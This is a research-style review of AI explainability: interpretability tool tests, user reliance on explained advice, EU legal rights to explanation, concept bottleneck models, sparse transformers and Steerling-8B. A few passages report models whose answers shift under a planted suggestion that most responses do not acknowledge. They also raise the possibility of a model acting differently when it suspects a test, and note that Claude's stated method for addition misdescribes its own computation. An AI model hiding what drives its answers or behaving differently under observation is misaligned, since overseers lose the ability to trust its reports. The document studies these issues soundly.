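The prediction test excluded every tool that intervenes, because editing the prompt would reveal the right answer directly and activation patching would come close. The negative result therefore applies to three ways of reading activations, but not to patching or other methods that change them.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, show what such a method can add. They gave two models accounts of personal disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but only 113 of 500 responses acknowledged it. Gemma's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and a search found four acknowledgements in 500 responses.

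Im and colleagues traced the influence by keeping a response fixed and comparing the model's next-word probabilities with and without the suggestion. They trained a small network to edit the activations to reproduce the difference, and used integrated gradients to find the edits that mattered most. Many of these edits were at the question itself or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Patching the original models at these positions confirmed that they carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. But this method starts with two prompts already known to produce different behaviour, so it helps locate an influence rather than predict whether there is one.

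Anyone who can run a model can also test an edit directly, so predicting the result has little practical value. Karvonen and colleagues intend their test as a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model changed its behaviour because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. If a tool fails on questions whose answers researchers can check, they should trust it less on the others, though the two kinds of question may differ in important ways. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

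Correct predictions also don't show which internal process produced the behavior. The explanation "Gemma is misled by the parameter names" correctly predicts the effect of renaming them, but it fits at least two mechanisms. Gemma might never compute the correct range, 2 to 11, and instead rely on what functions with a minimum and a maximum usually do. Or it might compute the correct range and then overwrite it with the more familiar one. Both accounts predict that the error will nearly vanish when the names become a and b, so reading either would improve an observer's predictions equally. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look for the correct range in Gemma's activations before it writes the wrong one, then change that representation to see whether the answer depends on it.

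## What can users, scientists and courts conclude from an explanation?

The observers in the prediction tests only had to say how a model would behave, but people who use a model at work usually have to decide whether to act on its output. An explanation helps with that decision if it leads them to follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

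In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also read an explanation of the advice in ordinary language. Those who did followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those without explanations (odds ratio 1.26). They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those without explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

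The explanations made decisions more accurate overall, but this can happen even if nobody gets better at spotting wrong advice. Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow advice on a two-option question, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the advice is right 75% of the time, they gain 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points from correct advice and lose 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points from wrong advice, a net gain of 2.5 points in accuracy. If the advice is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation lowers their accuracy by 1 point.

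The experiment tested another kind of disclosure. The system combined photographs with technical specifications, and some participants saw its separate output for each source. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the system was right equally often whether or not the two outputs agreed. Participants who could see the outputs agree still followed the advice more. Seeing them disagree did not change how much participants followed it. Outside the experiment, agreement between sources may well be a sign of accuracy, so trusting it is not always a mistake.

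Earlier research gives little reason to expect more from explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. People also reject good advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Participants kept their wrong answer about half the time when the AI was right, and switched about a third of the time when they had been right themselves.

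Fluent explanations may lead users to trust a model too much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which people took GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations as a sign of competence and followed its recommendations even when these were wrong.

Explanations have helped people judge AI advice in some experiments. In one cited by Mishra and colleagues, people shown feature scores accepted more correct advice and were no less likely to override wrong advice. In another, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was wrong, though overly complex explanations can mislead.

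These mixed results make more sense if an explanation's value depends on whether it helps the reader check the answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews research suggesting that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. It also describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For example, a reader can check a claim about a contract against a quoted clause in seconds, but usually can't check an answer against a list of feature scores.

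An explanation can help users check a model's answer without being faithful to how the model computed it. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 misdescribes its computation, but a reader can use it to confirm the answer. The attribution graph probably describes the computation more accurately, but it is much less useful for checking the sum. So if an explanation improves users' decisions, that is weak evidence that it is faithful, and a more faithful explanation may not improve their decisions.

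### From the model to the phenomenon

Scientists often train a network on data about a phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. A reliability check compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

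A 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the markers that distinguish left from right. The researchers confirmed the role of the markers with an intervention. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

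The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The heat maps were faithful and helped expose the problem, but they highlighted a marker in the same way as a cloudy patch of lung. To recognise the marker as irrelevant, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

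Testing at more hospitals won't always reveal such a shortcut. Oh and Jin consider a model that relies on how patients are positioned for the X-ray instead of on signs of disease. If sick patients are always in one position and healthy patients in another, this model makes the same predictions as one that recognises the disease. Testing at more hospitals with the same pattern can't distinguish the two models. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one could, but researchers would have to alter an image to create one or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the hospitals, which the model and its explanation don't supply.

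Shortcuts often fail at a new hospital, so passing a test there is some evidence that a model relies on real signs of disease. The strength of that evidence depends on how many models that use shortcuts also pass. Suppose half of the candidate models rely on real signs and always pass, while 20% of the others pass. A model that passes then has a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83% of relying on real signs. But the 20% is an assumption. If the shortcut works at every hospital, all the other models pass too, and the probability stays at 50%.

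Even a model that uses no shortcut and is right about every possible case may work differently from the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose a natural process adds two quantities and then doubles the sum. The toy network that doubles each input and then adds the results would predict the output perfectly. A faithful explanation of that network would describe two parallel paths, which don't exist in the natural process. A scientist who happened to train the other toy network would get a true description of the process, but would have no better evidence that the description was true.

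Oh and Jin consider the reply that researchers could restrict training to models with the right causal structure. They accept that a faithful explanation might then describe the phenomenon correctly, but only because the researchers assumed that structure when they designed the model. The assumption also constrains the model only at the level of detail at which they specified it, so a model may have the right steps in the right order and still carry out each step differently from the phenomenon.

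An explanation of a network doesn't by itself separate the relevant features from accidents of the training data. To support a claim about the phenomenon the network models, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as an independently supported theory, results from similar systems whose workings are known, or an experiment on the phenomenon. For example, if a network trained on DNA relies on a short sequence to predict a gene's activity, biologists can alter that sequence in cells and measure the activity. An explanation can still suggest a hypothesis before anyone has such evidence. Oh and Jin accept the hypothesis as a candidate if researchers can relate it to existing theory or test it on the phenomenon, or if it agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is known.

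The argument is convincing, and the earlier sensor example is a simple case, because the model correctly uses a reading that is unrelated to the quantity it predicts. Oh and Jin acknowledge that careful scientists already look for outside evidence, but do not say how much is enough.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "to obtain an explanation" appear only in the preamble, which is not binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether the GDPR gives people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to information.

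The EU's highest court clarified the matter on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, a press release on the judgment). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but the Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information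 to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" require something close to faithfulness. Feature scores don't meet this standard on their own, because they can be identical for two networks that follow different procedures. A company whose model adds points for income and years in a job can state its procedure in a few sentences. A deep network may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a customer to understand.

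A company can tell people how different data would have changed the result without knowing how the network works inside. It can change one entry, run the model again and report the new result. Feature scores are a poor substitute, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably show even whether raising an input feature raises or lowers the output. But a rerun that changes only income can be misleading, because an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will also have spent less time in their current job, which could affect the decision too.

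Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for employment and access to essential services, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right applies even if a human makes the final decision. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the article, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the decision's main elements.

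No post-hoc method can establish the system's role in the procedure, because that role depends on what the organisation's staff do. A heat map looks the same whether a loan officer studies the application for an hour or accepts whatever the system recommends. Records of how often staff depart from the recommendations would be better evidence. The used-car experiment suggests that people may accept many wrong recommendations that they are free to reject.

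Feature attribution is better suited to identifying the main elements of a decision, but different methods can identify different elements, as they did in the earlier lending example.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, which apply to the systems covered by Article 86 only from 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

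The 2026 regulation also exempts most high-risk systems from the Act if they are on the market before the postponed rules take effect and their design does not later change significantly. A bank that keeps an older credit-scoring system unchanged might therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86, though its duties under the GDPR would remain.

### When the explainer has something to lose

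A bank that refuses a loan has little reason to help the applicant challenge the refusal. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish such cases from cooperative ones, such as debugging, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation. They argue that an explanation can help someone contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. A provider that misleads repeat customers may lose their trust, but this incentive to be truthful is weak when a customer asks for only one explanation.

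Their main technical point is that the provider can choose among many plausible explanations. When they applied LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE to one person's income prediction, the methods disagreed about which input features mattered most. In a widely used set of German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. A counterfactual explanation, as *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes it, is a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome.

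Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP scores could differ for a patient who got the same prediction from both. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a company can choose a plausible explanation that suits its interests, and that an outsider has no objective basis for rejecting it. Providers can also shape explanations to hide a factor.

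They then argue that an examiner who can check an explanation doesn't need it. Even a basic check requires running the model on new inputs, and an examiner who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups on a dataset the examiner chooses. Access to the source code and training data would allow more tests but still wouldn't identify one correct explanation. Experiments inside the network may not identify one either, since different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

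Bordt and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations can be useful when the parties share a goal, and that tests can rule out unreasonable methods. They also call for more research on which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish by querying a model.

Part of their argument depends on how vague the request for an explanation is. The four methods answer different questions, so some of the disagreement would disappear if the law specified the question. "What would the decision have been if this entry alone had been different?" has a definite answer for any fixed, deterministic model. Disagreement between two equally accurate models is also less of a problem for a particular applicant, because only one of them made the decision. An explanation can describe that model correctly even if the company could just as well have used another.

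Another advantage of counterfactual explanations is that recipients can sometimes check them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell have argued that such explanations can help people understand, contest and change decisions. If a bank tells an applicant that €4,000 more income would have secured the loan, and later refuses the same application with that income, the applicant has grounds for a complaint, unless the bank has changed its model. But the bank still decides which of the many true counterfactuals to mention. It could say that the applicant would have succeeded with ten more years of employment, and leave out that correcting a small error in the credit record would also have secured the loan.

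An examiner with direct access could look for that error. The procedure for trade secrets in C-203/22 may give a court or supervisory authority some of the information it would need. The 2026 regulation goes further for some systems, including certain ones built on general-purpose models, and lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide both access and explanations. Explanations could still help the examiner choose what to test, since a model with dozens of inputs has too many combinations to try them all. This use is more modest than the one Bordt and colleagues reject, because the examiner relies on the test results instead of the explanation.

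Some legal scholars think the law should require companies to justify their decisions instead of explaining how their models work. Bordt and colleagues quote Mireille Hildebrandt's view that data protection law requires a justification of the decision. A court can assess whether missed payments are a lawful reason to refuse a loan, and whether the applicant missed any, without knowing what happened inside the network. That may be enough to decide whether the refusal was permissible, but not whether the model also penalised the applicant for their ethnicity. Removing ethnicity from the inputs wouldn't rule this out, because a postcode or a name may carry much of the same information.

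## Does building the explanation into the model help?

A bank could avoid many disputes over explanations by using a model that people can follow directly. Suppose its model starts at 100 points, subtracts 20 for each missed payment and approves anyone with at least 70. An applicant with two missed payments gets 60 points and no loan. The calculation itself explains the decision, so the bank doesn't need a separate explanation that might not match the model.

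In 2018 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design instead of opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg object in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. For example, some researchers treated attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, as a built-in explanation. Later work cast doubt on this, partly by looking for different weights that accompany similar predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg want built-in explanations to pass the same tests as post-hoc ones.

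The points model would pass easily. Networks that process photographs or text are harder to constrain, and their designers have to choose which part of the computation to make readable.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, first predicts concepts that people understand and then uses them to predict the answer. To identify a bird, one network might estimate from a photograph how likely the bird is to have black wings or to be medium-sized. A second network, often just a weighted sum, predicts the species from these estimates. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, and often minimises

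error in predicting the species + λ × error in predicting the concepts

where λ sets the balance between the two. Users can also correct a concept. A radiologist who knows that an X-ray shows bone spurs can set that concept to 1, and the second network recalculates its prediction.

The main weakness of this design is leakage, where concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and the first network outputs 0.8 for every crow and 0.9 for every raven. Both values correctly indicate black wings, so the concept looks accurate. But the second network can use the difference to separate the species, and a user who sees only "black wings" can't know how. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that accurate concepts can leak in this way.

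Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If crows and ravens are the only birds and equally common, the true label reveals 0 bits about the species, while the model's value reveals 1 bit, enough to identify it.

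Rounding the concept values to yes or no would stop this leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottlenecks that do so. In the example, however, the second network would then have to guess between crow and raven, because the listed concepts don't distinguish them.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so an accurate model needs some leakage. In one experiment, models had to identify bird species with labels for only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that also had 500 unlabelled activations and predicted the concepts about equally well.

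Espinosa Zarlenga had also trained the second model to identify the species when given the correct values of all the concepts, so that it would learn to use them. On average, 4.3 of the five activations it weighted most heavily for each species were also among the top five in the model without leakage. Without this extra training, the average was 2.0.

This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way. But the concepts are not a full explanation, because most of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from the unlabelled activations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but prefers that to a much less accurate model.

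A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one, but only because that design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by replacing a model's concept values with the correct ones, which should not lower accuracy if the model relies on what the concepts mean. It also shuffles the concepts, and such a model should then do no better than chance. One existing design leaked strongly in these tests because its final layer used information about the answer contained in the exact concept values.

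### Networks with very few connections

Another approach simplifies the network's connections without specifying which concepts it should use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was left. Each neuron could then interact with only a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

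The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. They could still do the tasks when the researchers fixed the rest of the model at its average activations, and removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

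The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

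Another circuit determines whether a list gets one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised from this that the method should fail on long lists, an error nobody had built into the task. For example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the model would wrongly close the longer list with one bracket. The full model did make this kind of mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

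*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which was not true of an ordinary model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce competitive frontier models. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day. They acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

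Researchers have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned conversions between the two sets of activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. But a sparse model used this way is a replacement model, so it could reproduce the ordinary model's behaviour by different steps, as a transcoder can.

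### Agreement and validity

Guide Labs tried to build explanations into a larger language model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. The company's paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), gives the definition of faithfulness discussed earlier. Each of the definition's two conditions rules out a common failure of post-hoc methods.

The first condition, agreement, requires the attribution to predict what an intervention will do:

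|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the measured change in a token's logit, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution predicts, and ξ is the largest acceptable error. Gradients can fail this test, as in the earlier example where the gradient was 0 although setting the input to zero would lower the output by 1. Probes can fail too, because they may detect information that the model never uses.

The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on the kind of altered state the intervention creates. Methods such as SHAP can break this condition by replacing a word with zeros or a random token. An attribution could then predict the change in the logit perfectly and still misrepresent the word's normal role, because the unfamiliar input may have caused the change.

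Steerling's training addresses this by hiding random tokens behind a special mask and having the model fill them in, so the mask becomes a familiar sign that a word is missing. Guide Labs scores each word using integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. This is better than an arbitrary baseline, but integrated gradients also runs the model on blends of the mask and the word, which masking never produces.

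### How Steerling uses concepts

Steerling also has a concept module between its last transformer layer and the final scoring step. Guide Labs built a library of 33,732 named concepts by having a language model tag millions of documents and then grouping similar tags. It labelled the training text with these concepts and gave the model about 101,000 further concepts without names. The module splits the transformer's final activation h into three parts:

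h = k + u + ε

where k comes from named concepts, u from unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. Because the final scoring step is linear, each logit splits in the same way. If the parts contribute 2, 2.5 and 0.5, the logit is 5, and removing a named concept that contributes 0.8 lowers it by exactly 0.8. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

This exactness is weaker evidence than it seems. The remainder is defined as h − k − u, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless, just as error nodes make an attribution graph match the original model. Guide Labs therefore also measures the concepts' share of each logit:

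(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |ε|)

with each letter now standing for that part's contribution to the logit. The average share was 89% after the last stage of training, but this includes the unnamed concepts. If the three contributions were 1, 8 and 1, the share would be 90%, although the named concepts supplied only a tenth of the logit. Removing the remainder altogether would force everything through the concepts, but in a smaller test model this reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, from about 36% to 31%.

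Some evidence supports the names. In a small study covering 34 concepts, people rated possible names for each concept from 1 to 5 after seeing words typical of the text labelled with it. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. These ratings show that the names suit the training text, but not that the model uses the concepts accordingly. To test the model's use of the concepts, a language model rated how well each name matches the tokens that its concept makes more likely, and the average was 3.81 out of 5.

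Interventions in earlier layers were a harder test. After the main training run, adding a concept's direction in those layers often produced poor text, and some less common concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to these interventions. The score for expressing the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, so control through the concepts improved but remained far from complete.

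Steerling's concepts can also carry information that their names don't describe, a problem known as leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concept's score could correctly predict the effect of removing it, but its name wouldn't fully explain that effect. None of the paper's four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage or compares the scores for input words with the effect of masking them. A measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 during the final stage of training, while the other measures stayed the same or improved.

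### The cost in performance

Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. It did slightly better than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but worse than Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). These older open models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the concept module lowers the score.

Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module, across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. It concluded that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. This is encouraging, but the trend is hard to extrapolate. The same concept library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which exaggerates how quickly the larger ones improve.

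### Which limits would remain

Some problems with post-hoc explanations arise because nobody trained the model to be explained. Researchers test it with inputs unlike its training data, search for readable units in tangled activations, or study an imperfect replacement model. Training can reduce these problems. Steerling learns a way to represent a missing word during training, and the sparse transformers have circuits small enough to draw without a replacement model.

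Other problems arise from compressing a large computation into a short account, and they remain whether the explanation is built into the model or added afterwards. If 22 concepts don't contain enough information to identify a bird, a strict bottleneck makes the model less accurate, while a leaky one makes the explanation less complete. Steerling puts the missing information into unnamed concepts and a remainder, which at least makes some of the gap measurable. A post-hoc summary may omit that information without any sign.

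A readable final step also leaves the earlier steps unexplained. Steerling's concept scores could show that a concept about Texas contributed to the answer "Austin", but not how the transformer got from "Dallas" to that concept. Guide Labs doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable.

The sparse transformers expose the whole computation, but it can still be long. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions, and suggest that people may need automated tools to understand them. Those tools would have to summarise the circuits, and researchers would have to test the summaries for faithfulness, as they would any other post-hoc explanation.
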